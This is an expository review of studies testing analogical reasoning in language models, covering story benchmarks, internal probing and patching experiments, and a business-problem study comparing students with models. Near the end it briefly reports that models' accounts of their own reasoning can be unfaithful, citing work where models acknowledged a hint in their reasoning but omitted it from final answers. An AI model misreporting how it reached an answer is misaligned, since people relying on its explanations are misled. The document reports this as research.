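*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,096 questions of this kind, each with two candidate stories. In one query, a man with too many projects and too little time works as hard as he can, and his boss notices and offers him a raise. The right answer is about a woman in despair after a breakup. A friend persuades her to go to a party, where she meets a man, and tomorrow is their second anniversary. The distractor is about a man who has worked hard for ten years without a raise. He asks for one, his boss refuses, and he decides to slack off.

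The distractor shares a workplace, a boss and long hours with Johnny's story. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same question as an example in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*. In their account, Johnny's story ends in a reward and the distractor ends in a rejection, while the events of the breakup story match Johnny's throughout.

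This question pairs a far analogy with a near distractor. ARN also has near analogies, which resemble the query in both surface and structure, and far distractors, which resemble it in neither. The table gives one example of each type for Johnny. The nurse and dinner stories are only illustrations, while the other two come from ARN.

| | Right answer | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Near | A nurse struggles through weeks of double shifts, and her manager notices and promotes her | A man works hard for ten years, and his boss refuses him a raise |
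| Far | A woman in despair after a breakup goes to a party and meets a new partner | Two cooks each salt the same dinner, and nobody can eat it |

Taking one story from each column gives the four combinations. Sourati and colleagues used proverbs to decide which stories had the same structure. They started from 2,500 stories that online workers had written to illustrate 250 proverbs, and counted two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. They then compared the stories' characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations, and classed a distractor as near if it matched the query on at least three of the five.

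The table shows the share of right answers without any worked examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Right answer | Distractor | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 98.6% | 94.0% | 88.1% |
| Near | Near | 97.2% | 92.5% | 81.3% |
| Far | Far | 96.8% | 57.1% | 50.4% |
| Far | Near | 91.4% | 29.1% | 21.7% |

GPT-4's 29.1% is stronger evidence of reliance on the surface than a score near 50% would have been. A model that simply missed the structure would guess, but GPT-4 chose the distractor 71% of the time. The second and fourth rows make the cleanest comparison, because they use the same queries and distractors and differ only in the right answer. Replacing a near analogy with a far one cost GPT-4 63 points and people 6. Some of that may have another cause, since GPT-3.5 drafted the near analogies to fit a given proverb and the researchers edited them,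 which could have made their message plainer. (The human figures come from two research assistants, who answered 120 of the questions.)

The prompt had told the models to look for a shared high-level message. When Sourati and colleagues asked only for the more similar story, GPT-4's score on the hardest combination fell to 17.7%, so the instruction helped, but GPT-4 still did poorly with it. Distractors misled GPT-4 most when their characters did similar things to those in the query. This is a problem for policy advice, where a similar action, such as seizing a canal, often brings a precedent to mind.

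A high score on the hardest combination alone would be weak evidence of reasoning from structure, because a solver could get one by always choosing the less similar story. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained to answer questions, scored 75% on the hardest combination and only 61% on the easiest, a pattern that reasoning from structure would be unlikely to produce.

GPT-4's explanations also did not reliably match its choices. In one query story, a bee pollinates a flower at the wrong time of day and the flower wilts. The right match was a story about a pastor who preaches for two hours at a football tournament, but GPT-4 chose one about a man who tries to win a princess with flattery. It explained that both stories were about going against the expected order of things, an explanation that Sourati and colleagues judged to fit the pastor story.

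When the prompt included worked examples that first stated each story's proverb, the GPT models' scores rose by up to 30 points on far analogies but fell on near ones. The models could therefore recognise many of the far analogies, but usually did not do so unless the prompt showed them how.

### Longer stories and more candidates

*AnaloBench* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested far analogies without a deliberately misleading distractor. It uses 340 stories, mostly one sentence long, in groups that share a pattern. For example, "You can't pour from an empty cup" belongs with "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". The writers had to avoid repeating topics or words within a group. GPT-4 then expanded each story into two longer versions, of about 10 and about 30 sentences. The solver had to pick the matching story from four candidates.

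| | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3% | 46.4% | 30.8% |
| Claude 2 | 68.2% | 30.2% | 25.9% |

On the longest stories, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did little better than guessing, which would score 25%. GPT-4 did better, scoring 7 points below people on single sentences and 13 points below on the longest stories. (The paper's text gives the second gap as 28.8 points, which contradicts its table.) The human scores come from three people who answered 30 to 50 questions at each length and settled their disagreements by discussion, so it is uncertain whether GPT-4's gap widens with length. These people found the 30-sentence stories easier than the 10-sentence ones because the added details helped them tell the candidates apart.

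Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 to pick the ten best matches from a bank of 200 stories. They measured precision, the share of picks that were right, and recall, the share of right stories that were picked. Both models did about as well as picking at random, except GPT-4 Turbo on one-sentence stories. But the longest bank was 110,000 tokens, and models of that period handled long inputs badly, so this result may have little to do with analogy.

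### Ranking twenty stories

Newer models do much better. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) reused the 872 ARN stories that were grammatical enough. In early trials they found that choosing between one right and one wrong candidate was trivially easy for the models, but they give no scores. So they gave each model 20 candidates per query and asked it to score each from 0 to 10. The right answers included near and far analogies, and the wrong answers included near and far distractors.

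Their main measure was mean average precision, which rewards a model for putting right stories ahead of wrong ones. Suppose that five of the 20 candidates are right and a model ranks them 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th and 9th. At each right story, take the share of stories so far that are right:

1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5, 5/9

The average of these is 0.82. Averaging again over all queries gives the mean average precision, which is 1 if every right story comes before every wrong one.

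| Model | Mean average precision | Right story scored above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 45% |

The last column compares pairs of stories, so a coin toss would get 50%. By that measure, the two small Llama models did no better than chance, while GPT-5.2 and Claude clearly did. A related score, which depends only on how high the first right story ranks, was 0.91 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude, so their top-ranked story was right for at least 82% of the queries. That percentage is more relevant for an adviser who will cite a single precedent.

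These results make it unlikely that current models follow surface similarity as GPT-4 did in 2023. They don't show how much of the tendency remains, because McGovern and colleagues did not report near and far analogies separately. The researchers also had no human scores for comparison. ARN had been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training. Other evidence on recent models is scarce. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, knew of no systematic assessment of models as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor.

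Small models still do much worse on far analogies than on near ones. Khojasteh and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B lists of the events in ARN stories. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B got 79% right on near analogies and 42% on far ones, while Llama-3.1-8B got 75% and 41%. This matters to anyone who would run a small model privately to keep sensitive questions off a company's servers.

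### What the probes read from Llama

A model might represent a parallel internally even when its answers don't reflect it. To check for this, McGovern and colleagues recorded Llama's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, and condensed them into one list of numbers per story. They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to give pairs of lists higher scores when their stories shared a proverb. The probe could then rank the candidates in the model's place.

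On the stories, the best probe scored 0.35, the same as Llama's own answers. McGovern and colleagues concluded that the model represents these analogies only weakly. Even that may overstate what the model represents. The paper gives the numbers of right and wrong candidates only as "X" and "Y", but if five of 20 stories were right, a random order would also average 0.35.

They ran the same comparison on Latin sermons by Augustine, where the task was to find phrases built on the same pattern, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". The probe scored 0.93 and the model's answers only 0.18. The paper's title is based on this gap, but the probe may simply have picked up position, in which case its score is little evidence about whether Llama recognises rhetoric. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a program given only the distance between two phrases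 scored 0.98. The model's prompts had shuffled the candidates to remove that clue.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GEB-Bench*, found a different gap in newer models, between naming an abstract pattern and recognizing it in a story. They asked models to name the pattern in a picture from four options, and separately to choose which of four stories had the same pattern. GPT-5.5 named the pattern correctly 88% of the time but chose the right story only 72% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88% and 66%.

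The models made matching errors even on questions where they had correctly labelled the picture and all four stories one at a time. Gemini, for instance, correctly labelled both a picture of cubbyholes and a story that repeated one sentence template as tiling, yet it matched the picture to a story with alternating speakers. These errors suggest that a model can describe two cases correctly and still fail to connect them. They are only indirect evidence about advice, because the patterns lie in how the stories are told rather than in cause and effect.

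### Similar scores, different difficulties

A model can also score well on story analogies without relying on their structure. Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) reused the 18 sets of stories that Lewis and Mitchell had reordered and reworded, in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*. In one set, a principal raises his own salary but not the teachers', and an angry teacher burns down his office. Both possible matches are about a sailor who attacks his captain's cabin with dynamite. In the correct match, the sailor wants revenge because the captain is taking a holiday and making everyone else stay aboard. In the wrong one, he acts out of impatience, before the captain has announced anything.

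Inani and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to turn each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then picked the candidate whose embedding was closer to the query's. This procedure has no separate step for working out causes, yet it picked the right story in 78% of the sets, compared with 84.7% for people. However, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between how strongly the embeddings favoured the right story and how many people chose it. Eighteen sets are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but nothing suggests that the procedure and the people relied on the same information.

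The larger chat models in the study were about as accurate as people. GPT-4o scored 82% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 85%. But their difficulties did not significantly match people's.

One set on which the models and people differed begins with a story about a mockingbird that sings all summer. When the cold comes, it sings for a squirrel in the hope of getting some seeds, but the squirrel refuses because the singing is terrible. The story closely resembles Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, except that in the fable the singer gets nothing because it has been idle. The wrong candidate keeps the fable's moral: a mother refuses her son money because he wasted his time while she worked. The models may have favored this candidate because it matched the familiar version, though a single example cannot establish that.

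### A shared moral and a shared cause

All these tests include the right story among the candidates. Petersen and colleagues point out that a list of options removes the need for retrieval. A minister asking for advice does not provide such a list. If models recall cases by surface similarity, as people tend to, GPT-5.2 might rank the Mexican oil dispute above Munich when given both, but never mention Mexico without such a list. Because ARN always includes a right answer, a model also never has to conclude that no precedent fits.

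Proverbs are also a loose standard for judging whether two stories share a structure. Sourati and colleagues argue that a proverb summarises a story's causal structure, but this is only sometimes true. Johnny got his raise because he worked hard and his boss noticed, whereas the woman found a partner because a friend persuaded her to go to a party. The stories share a moral, roughly that hard times can end well, but nothing she did corresponds to his overtime. Someone wondering whether hard work will earn them a raise would learn more from the distractor, in which the same effort had the opposite result.

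McGovern and colleagues give a similar example of a very hard question. In the first story, a new chief executive rushes into buying a startup, which turns out to cost the company a fortune. The correct match, which shares the proverb "Hindsight is always twenty-twenty", is about someone who keeps burning the turkey. The distractor is about another new chief executive, who orders a different chip for a laptop and then learns that the whole machine needs redesigning. For a board considering an acquisition, the distractor would probably be more useful than the correct match.

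Each story was also written from a proverb, so its intended lesson was known, whereas historical events have no agreed lesson. A model could correctly notice that Eden's account of Suez and the usual account of Munich both illustrate "give them an inch and they'll take a mile", which would count as a success in this design. Eden's adviser would still have had to find out whether Nasser in fact wanted more.

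## Evidence from inside the models

A model can complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" by working out that the first pair is a book and its author, then finding the author of *1984*. It can also produce "George Orwell" because that name so often appears near *1984* in its training data. Both methods give the same answer, so a score doesn't distinguish them. Altering the question helps, but people then argue about whether the altered version needs some extra skill, as they did over letter puzzles. Some researchers therefore examine what happens inside the model while it answers. They need the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, so nearly all of this work uses models that anyone can download.

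### Reading activity and altering it

A language model computes a list of numbers for each token of text at every layer. Components called attention heads copy information between tokens. The numbers at the last token determine what the model writes next.

Researchers can read information from these numbers, either by training a probe on them or by inserting them into a second prompt that makes the model describe them in words. Either method can show that the numbers contain information about a relation, but the model may not use that information.

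Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. They can block one token from receiving information from another, or they can use patching, which replaces the activity at some point with activity recorded on a different prompt. Altering the activity gives stronger evidence than only reading it, although a crude enough change will disrupt any model. In a good experiment, researchers therefore predict which new answer the change should produce and check that similar changes elsewhere don't have the same effect.

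### Extracting a relation and applying it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used both methods on Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which date from 2023 and 2024. They first dropped questions a model could answer by association, for example if it completed "*1984* is to" with "George Orwell" without seeing the first pair. They also dropped questions where the model didn't know the facts, so ignorance could not explain a failure. For each model they then sampled 500 analogies it got right and 500 it got wrong.

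Blocking the last token from attending to *Persuasion* made little difference. Blocking it from attending to "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers harmed performance much more, so the information used from the first pair seems to collect at "Jane Austen". Lee and colleagues then decoded the information at these two positions. Facts about Austen and *1984* were present whether or not the model went on to answer correctly, but the relation "author of" was present much more often when the answer was correct.

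The researchers also tried to repair the failures. First they replaced the opening pair with one that had worked for the same relation, such as a different book and its author. For the analogies that still failed, they copied the model's internal activity at the second name to the word "as", which links the two pairs.

| | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
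| Remaining failures repaired by patching | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Repaired in total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The patching results suggest that the models sometimes represented the relation but did not apply it to the new case. People tend to have more trouble noticing that an earlier case is relevant than applying it. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students could use the fortress story once somebody told them it might help.

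The patching figures are probably too high, because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of layers and reported the best one. The repairs also covered only three relations (author, composer and official language), and 38% to 50% of the failures were not fixed by either one.

### The Mutual Alignment Score

Lee and colleagues' second experiment used short stories. Each question had a source story, a matching story with few words in common, and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. To measure how well two stories correspond inside the model, they defined a Mutual Alignment Score:

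1. For each token in the source story, find the token in the other story with the most similar list of numbers.
2. Keep the pair only if the match also holds in reverse, so that each token is the other's closest match.
3. Divide the number of pairs kept by the number of tokens in the shorter story.

Two stories of 12 and 10 tokens with six such pairs would score 6/10, or 0.6. In one question, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs".

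When the model chose correctly, the matching story scored higher than the distractor, with the widest gap in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. Shared nouns ought to raise the distractor's score, so they can't easily explain the first result. (A probe also separated matching stories from distractors with 82.9% accuracy, but it could have done so just by detecting shared nouns.)

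However, the score covers only part of mapping. It is higher when items pair one to one, but it doesn't measure whether the paired items stand in the same relations. Pairing Nasser with Hitler and the canal with the Rhineland could score well whether or not Nasser wanted more territory. Lee and colleagues also only read this activity and did not alter it, so the alignment may accompany a good choice without causing it.

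### A circuit for abstract rules

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where word associations don't help. The model sees groups of random words that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and must finish the last group. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "cloud spoon cloud", the group "tiger door" should end with "tiger". Llama3-70B got 95% right after two examples.

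Three sets of attention heads, working in order, turned out to be responsible.

| Stage | What the heads do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract the symbols | Label each word by its role in its group | "Lamp" is A and "river" is B |
| Apply the rule | Predict the next role from the earlier groups | After A and B comes A |
| Retrieve the item | Find the word with that role in the current group | A is "tiger" |

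To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues gave the same word different roles. The last "lamp" is an A in "lamp river lamp" (ABA) but a B in "river lamp lamp" (ABB). When they copied the activity of a few heads at that word from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the answer that the source prompt's pattern requires. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero when they switched off the most important heads of any stage, but switching off other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left.

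The heads' output kept some trace of the particular words, so the labels were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the three stages in much smaller models (Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B). After a single example, Gemma got 17% of the ABA patterns right. Patching in activity from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 88%, whereas patching randomly chosen heads lowered it to 9%. A prompt with no examples doesn't indicate any rule, but the model followed ABA 56% of the time when activity from an ABA prompt was patched in, and ABB 73% of the time when the activity came from an ABB prompt. So the circuit is already there without examples, and examples seem to strengthen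 its signal.

Wessel then looked for the circuit in letter puzzles, using only Gemma. One rule moved the last letter forward (a b c becomes a b d) and the other moved the first letter back (b c d becomes a c d). The same three stages appeared. The leading head for retrieval and the leading head for applying the rule were the same as in the word patterns, but different heads did the abstracting. The difference is plausible, since noticing that two words are identical has little to do with knowing that d follows c. It also suggests that a model may have a general way to apply relations but have to learn to recognise each kind separately. These puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, so they don't show what happens with a shuffled one.

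### Concept vectors

If a model represents a relation abstractly, the representation should stay the same when the wording changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this on two sizes of Llama 3.1. They presented relations such as "opposite of" in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions, and searched for attention heads whose output depended on the relation and not the format. They added up the outputs of the best three to get what they call a concept vector. For opposites and categories, this vector changed little between versions. Its average similarity was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where 1 means the same direction. The vector sometimes represented the correct relation even when the model's answer was wrong.

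They found no such vector for "next" or "previous". The larger model named the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with 98% accuracy, but its internal activity differed between kinds of task. On letter-string puzzles, its accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to 10% with two letters out of place and 0% with ten. There were only about 20 puzzles per alphabet, and the method can miss more complicated representations. Still, a model that has learned several familiar sequences without a general idea of "next" would fail in this way.

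*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, covered seven relations and four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The researchers ranked the heads by how consistently each represented a relation, and again by how much each affected the answer. The top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap in any model.

In one test, the researchers used a prompt that mixed English opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". They then added activity recorded while the model answered multiple-choice questions about opposites. Adding activity from the concept heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. Adding activity from the heads that drive answers raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the multiple-choice answers had begun with a bracket. The model had an abstract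 representation of opposites, but its answers relied mainly on heads that mixed the relation with the format.

This makes the symbolic circuit look somewhat less abstract than its name implies. Yang and colleagues found that the heads in their rule-applying stage were largely the same ones that drive answers (a correlation of 0.82). If those heads are also tied to a format in the word patterns, changing the format might disrupt the rule.

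### The parallelogram account

An older theory treats words as points in space and relations as directions. The step from "man" to "king" should then also lead from "woman" to "queen", so that the four words form a parallelogram. For any analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to D", the prediction is:

D ≈ B − A + C

People's answers often fit a cruder rule than the parallelogram, which is to name something close to C, the third term of the analogy. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 846 problems that people had already answered. Human raters preferred the models' answers by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only the most common answers. Raters tended to prefer a model's answers when those answers fitted the parallelogram better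 than people's did, but not when they were closer to C.

Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence that models compute parallelograms. Liu and colleagues measured the parallelogram fit in GloVe, a separate set of word vectors derived from which words occur together. When they repeated the measurement inside four of the models, the fit predicted the ratings much less well (standardised coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, against 0.19 for GloVe). Closeness to C also still predicted the full range of answers better than the parallelogram did, for both models and people. The parallelogram seems to describe good word analogies but not to explain how models find them.

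### Shortcuts learned in training

The same kind of network can learn either surface features or the underlying structure, depending on its training data. Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* In some versions, each word appeared only as an A or only as a B. With a vocabulary of 100 words, these networks did well on ordinary tests but failed when the words swapped roles, because they had learned which words belonged in which role. Networks trained with a larger vocabulary passed both tests.

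Li and Webb caution that large models may learn differently. But something similar could plausibly happen with history, where a few famous people nearly always appear in the same role. Chamberlain, for example, is the appeaser in almost everything written about Munich.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, describe another way surface similarity can guide a model. They proved that a simplified network trained on two things with a shared property forms similar internal representations of both. Whatever the network then learns about one carries over to the other. Experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly supported this. This is a sensible way to guess that a feathered animal lays eggs. But the shared property need not cause the one that carries over, so a model could equally infer that Nasser would demand more, as Hitler did, because both were authoritarian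 rulers.

Networks can also match items by role. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small networks on two sets of invented items that shared only their pattern of relations. The networks learned to match items across the sets, but only after memorising the individual facts and learning to combine them. They did not learn to do so when there were too few kinds of relation.

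### From a few words to a page of advice

Llama3-70B can complete patterns of random words, and researchers can change its answer by altering a word's role. This makes it hard to argue that language models only match surface features. But the same models also contain attention heads tied to particular formats, and probably surface shortcuts. A question about a blockade could engage any of these mechanisms.

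The tasks are also much simpler than advice. As in the story tests, the prompt supplies the source. The relation is a simple one, such as sameness or authorship, and the answer is usually one word. Even the "causal" relation in Opiełka and colleagues' follow-up consisted of pairs such as "stumble" and "fall", which a model can learn as vocabulary. An adviser model has to judge whether tolerating one seizure would encourage another. A reasoning model may do much of that in its written steps, so the activity behind any single word would show only a small part of the process. Most of the models studied are small or old, and outsiders can't inspect the internals of the commercial ones that a government is likely to consult.

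Researchers could try patching on advice itself, using one pair of briefings that differ only in the ruler's aim and another pair that differ only in the ruler's name. Within each pair, they would copy the model's activity at the changed words from one briefing to the other. If patching the name changed the recommendation more than patching the aim did, the model would be relying more on a surface detail than on what the ruler wants.

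## An experiment on choosing between analogies in business problems

A drone manufacturer is considering whether to stop selling its drones and charge customers by the flight hour instead. Rolls-Royce is a closer precedent than the obvious one, a razor company that sells a handle once and then earns its money on blades. Rolls-Royce keeps ownership of its jet engines, charges by the hour and bears risks that the customer used to bear. The razor company also combines a durable product with regular payments, but it profits from replacement parts, while the drone maker would still own the drones and have to pay for the parts.

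Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam use this example to explain the problem of matching in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, published in *Strategy Science* in February 2026. They then tested students and language models on matching. In their experiment, the solver reads two stories, receives a business problem and writes a solution, which may draw on either story or neither. The story benchmarks instead ask the solver to pick a story from a list.

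### Two stories and two problems

One story is the old tumour puzzle, along with its solution of converging beams. The other is about shipwrecked sailors who said dolphins had nudged them to an island. Biologists later found that dolphins nudge people in every direction, and only the sailors who happened to reach land came home to talk about it.

In the factory problem, a plant in a coastal city can no longer afford to bring in supplies by sea. Neither the roads nor the railway can carry everything, and an airport is not an option. In the training problem, a company offers its marketing staff a voluntary course that they can quit at any time. Those who finish report a 23% rise in productivity. The company then makes the course compulsory for the whole organisation, and productivity falls by 8%.

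| Story | Causal pattern | Problem it fits | Surface link to the other problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Several small flows take different routes and meet at one place | Factory | "Targeted" beams and targeted training |
| Dolphins | Only the successes report back, so the results look too good | Training | The sea |

Each story is therefore the right source for one problem and a distractor for the other. The participants, 199 students at a French business school, summarised and rated both stories, then had six minutes to solve one of the problems. Some received a hint that they could use one of the stories. Sen and colleagues recorded which story, if any, each participant said they had used.

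Eight models went through the same steps. Five were ordinary language models (GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B) and three were reasoning models (o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). Each model attempted each of the two problems 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 trials.

### Solving the problem

Choosing the right story is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving a problem. Someone can think of the dolphins and still not notice that the training results left out the people who quit, and someone else can notice this without thinking of the dolphins.

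Few students solved either problem. The hint raised their success rate from 6.3% to 8.7% on the factory problem and from 20.3% to 37.0% on the training course problem. Gick and Holyoak's students did better, and Sen and colleagues suggest that having to choose between two stories made the task harder. That may be so, but the problems were also new, and no group read only the right story.

The reasoning models did much better than the students once they had the hint, solving 60% to 100% of the problems. Grok 3 mini solved all of them. Most of the ordinary models still struggled with the factory problem, with success rates of 10% to 50% even with the hint. The models found the training problem easier and often identified the missing dropouts without a hint, presumably because their training data contains many discussions of survivorship bias (the mistake of judging from the successes alone).

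An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025), gives exact counts for GPT-4. Without the hint, GPT-4 solved the training problem in 14 of 15 trials and the factory problem in 1 of 15. With the hint, it solved the factory problem in all 15. This increase is good evidence that GPT-4 could use the structure of a distant source, because a tumour and a supply route have almost nothing in common on the surface, and the only change was a sentence telling the model that a story might help.

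### Precision and recall

Sen and colleagues measured solvers' choice of story by counting right uses, wrong uses and missed uses. A use was missed when the story was the right one for the problem but the solver did not claim to have used it.

- Precision = right uses ÷ (right uses + wrong uses)
- Recall = right uses ÷ (right uses + missed uses)

Without the hint, 3 of the 48 students with the factory problem claimed to have used the radiation story and 45 did not. Of the 59 students with the training problem, 4 claimed to have used it, though it was the wrong analogy for that problem. Precision for the radiation story is therefore 3 ÷ (3 + 4) = 0.43, and recall is 3 ÷ (3 + 45) = 0.06. For the dolphin story, precision is 13 ÷ (13 + 0) = 1.00 and recall is 13 ÷ (13 + 46) = 0.22. The table also includes the counts with the hint, which come from the earlier version.

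| Students | Right uses | Wrong uses | Missed uses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation, no hint | 3 | 4 | 45 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Dolphins, no hint | 13 | 0 | 46 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Radiation, hint | 12 | 6 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Dolphins, hint | 18 | 6 | 28 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The article's abstract concludes that people often overlooked valid analogies but rarely misapplied them. The counts clearly support the first claim. Without the hint, people did rarely misapply the dolphin analogy, but more than half of their uses of the radiation story were wrong. With the hint, a quarter to a third of all uses were wrong.

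Choosing the right story also did not guarantee a solution. With the hint, 12 students used the radiation story on the factory problem, but only 4 students solved that problem, so at least 8 used the right story without finding the solution.

The abstract also reports that models "did not miss valid analogies", but this is true only with the hint. Without it, Gemma had perfect recall and every other model had near-zero recall. The hint raised recall to 100% for all the others except Mistral, which stayed at zero.

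Precision followed a similar pattern. Without the hint, it was near zero for most models, but a zero doesn't always mean that a model chose badly. In the earlier version, GPT-4 never claimed to have used either story when it had no hint. Its precision was therefore undefined (zero divided by zero), and the researchers recorded it as 0. With the hint, the reasoning models improved most, in the best case to a precision of about 90%.

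### Claiming both stories

Perfect recall sounds impressive, but a solver can get it by claiming every story every time. GPT-4 came very close to doing that.

| Share claiming the story, with the hint | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students, radiation | 26% | 13% |
| Students, dolphins | 39% | 13% |
| GPT-4, radiation | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-4, dolphins | 100% | 100% |

With two stories and one right answer, always claiming both gives a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. GPT-4's actual figures were 1.00 for recall and 0.50 to 0.52 for precision, so its claims carried almost no information about which story fitted. The students' claims did carry some, at least for the dolphins. (The difference for the radiation story could plausibly be chance.)

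Sen and colleagues call this over-application and attribute it to a demand effect, meaning that the model treats the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy. This is plausible, since the same models rarely mentioned the stories without the hint. But it doesn't fully explain the result, because the hint mentioned using one story, not two. A minister who asks an adviser model "which historical case does this resemble?" gives it much the same hint, and can expect an analogy whether or not a good one exists.

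The results for the reasoning models are more encouraging. At least one reached a precision of 90%. A model that always claimed both stories could not do this, so that reasoning model was rejecting most of the wrong stories while still claiming the right ones.

### When the wrong story comes with a good explanation

Sen and colleagues also read the models' 256 answers in the hinted trials and found 84, about a third, that applied the dolphin story to the factory or the radiation story to the training course. They could classify 82 of these as either surface errors, which relied on a shared feature, or structural errors, which carried over a causal pattern that did not belong.

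In one surface error, from the earlier version, GPT-4 cited the dolphins and proposed moving the factory's goods with underwater drones. Other answers made the same kind of error by going from "targeted beams" to "targeted training programs", although aiming a beam doesn't explain why the pilot's results were misleading. A structural error would be to argue that the factory's manager had heard only from late drivers, and that supplies were therefore fine. That answer would apply the dolphins' causal pattern correctly, but to a problem that doesn't have it.

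On the training problem, surface errors made up as much as 80% of the mistakes by students and by most of the ordinary models, but 50% to 100% of the reasoning models' mistakes were structural. A typical structural mistake began with the doctor, who divides a single strong beam because it would harm healthy tissue. The answer then applied the same reasoning to the company: a single course for everybody harms some departments, so the company should divide it into a separate course for each.

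This complicates the question of surface versus structure. A model that reasons this way has carried over a connected set of causal relations, as Gentner's systematicity principle would predict, rather than being misled by shared vocabulary. But those relations aren't the ones that produced the misleading result. A tester who changes a fact and watches the advice might miss the mistake, because the model might respond sensibly to some changes. It might drop its proposal if told that all the departments do the same work, yet keep it if told that nobody had quit the pilot. To catch the error, the tester has to change the fact on which the right explanation depends.

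The two kinds of error may not be sharply distinct, however. The published article lists the one-size-fits-all inference as a recurrent structural error of reasoning models. In the earlier version, GPT-4 gave nearly the same argument, that a one-size-fits-all approach can do harm in both radiation therapy and training, and the researchers listed it as an example of a surface error. If the same comparison can go in either category, some of the apparent shift from surface to structural errors may reflect a change in how the researchers coded errors.

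Whether GPT-4's answer was wrong is also debatable, and an experienced manager might have given it most of the marks. The pilot taught marketing methods to marketing staff, and the company then imposed the course on everybody. If the course suited only the marketing department, that would explain part of the fall in productivity. GPT-4's answer also added that employees who expected no benefit could opt out of the pilot, which is close to the intended solution.

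### How much the numbers can bear

The samples are small. Of the students' 7 uses of the radiation story, 3 were right, so their true precision on it could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Sixteen runs of one model are also less independent than 16 students, because they share the same training and tend to give similar answers, as Sen and colleagues acknowledge. The 82 errors average about ten per model, so a figure such as "100% structural" may describe only a few answers. The experiment used just two stories and two problems, so a quirk in either problem affects every result.

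Precision and recall also depend on what solvers said about how they reasoned. A model may use the radiation story to solve the factory problem without mentioning it, or claim to have used the dolphin story because the hint seemed to call for a story. Other work suggests that such omissions are common. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared models' final answers with the reasoning they wrote beforehand, and found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answers.

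Grading errors may also have affected the results. Sen and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each solution contained the right causal pattern, by comparing its meaning with a list of causal steps and checking their order. GPT-5's grades agreed with earlier hand grading for 82% of the students and up to 93% of the model answers. This agreement is fairly high, but even a few percentage points of error matter when only 4 of 46 students solved a problem. In *Lie to Me*, two automatic graders differed by almost 13 percentage points on the same set of answers.

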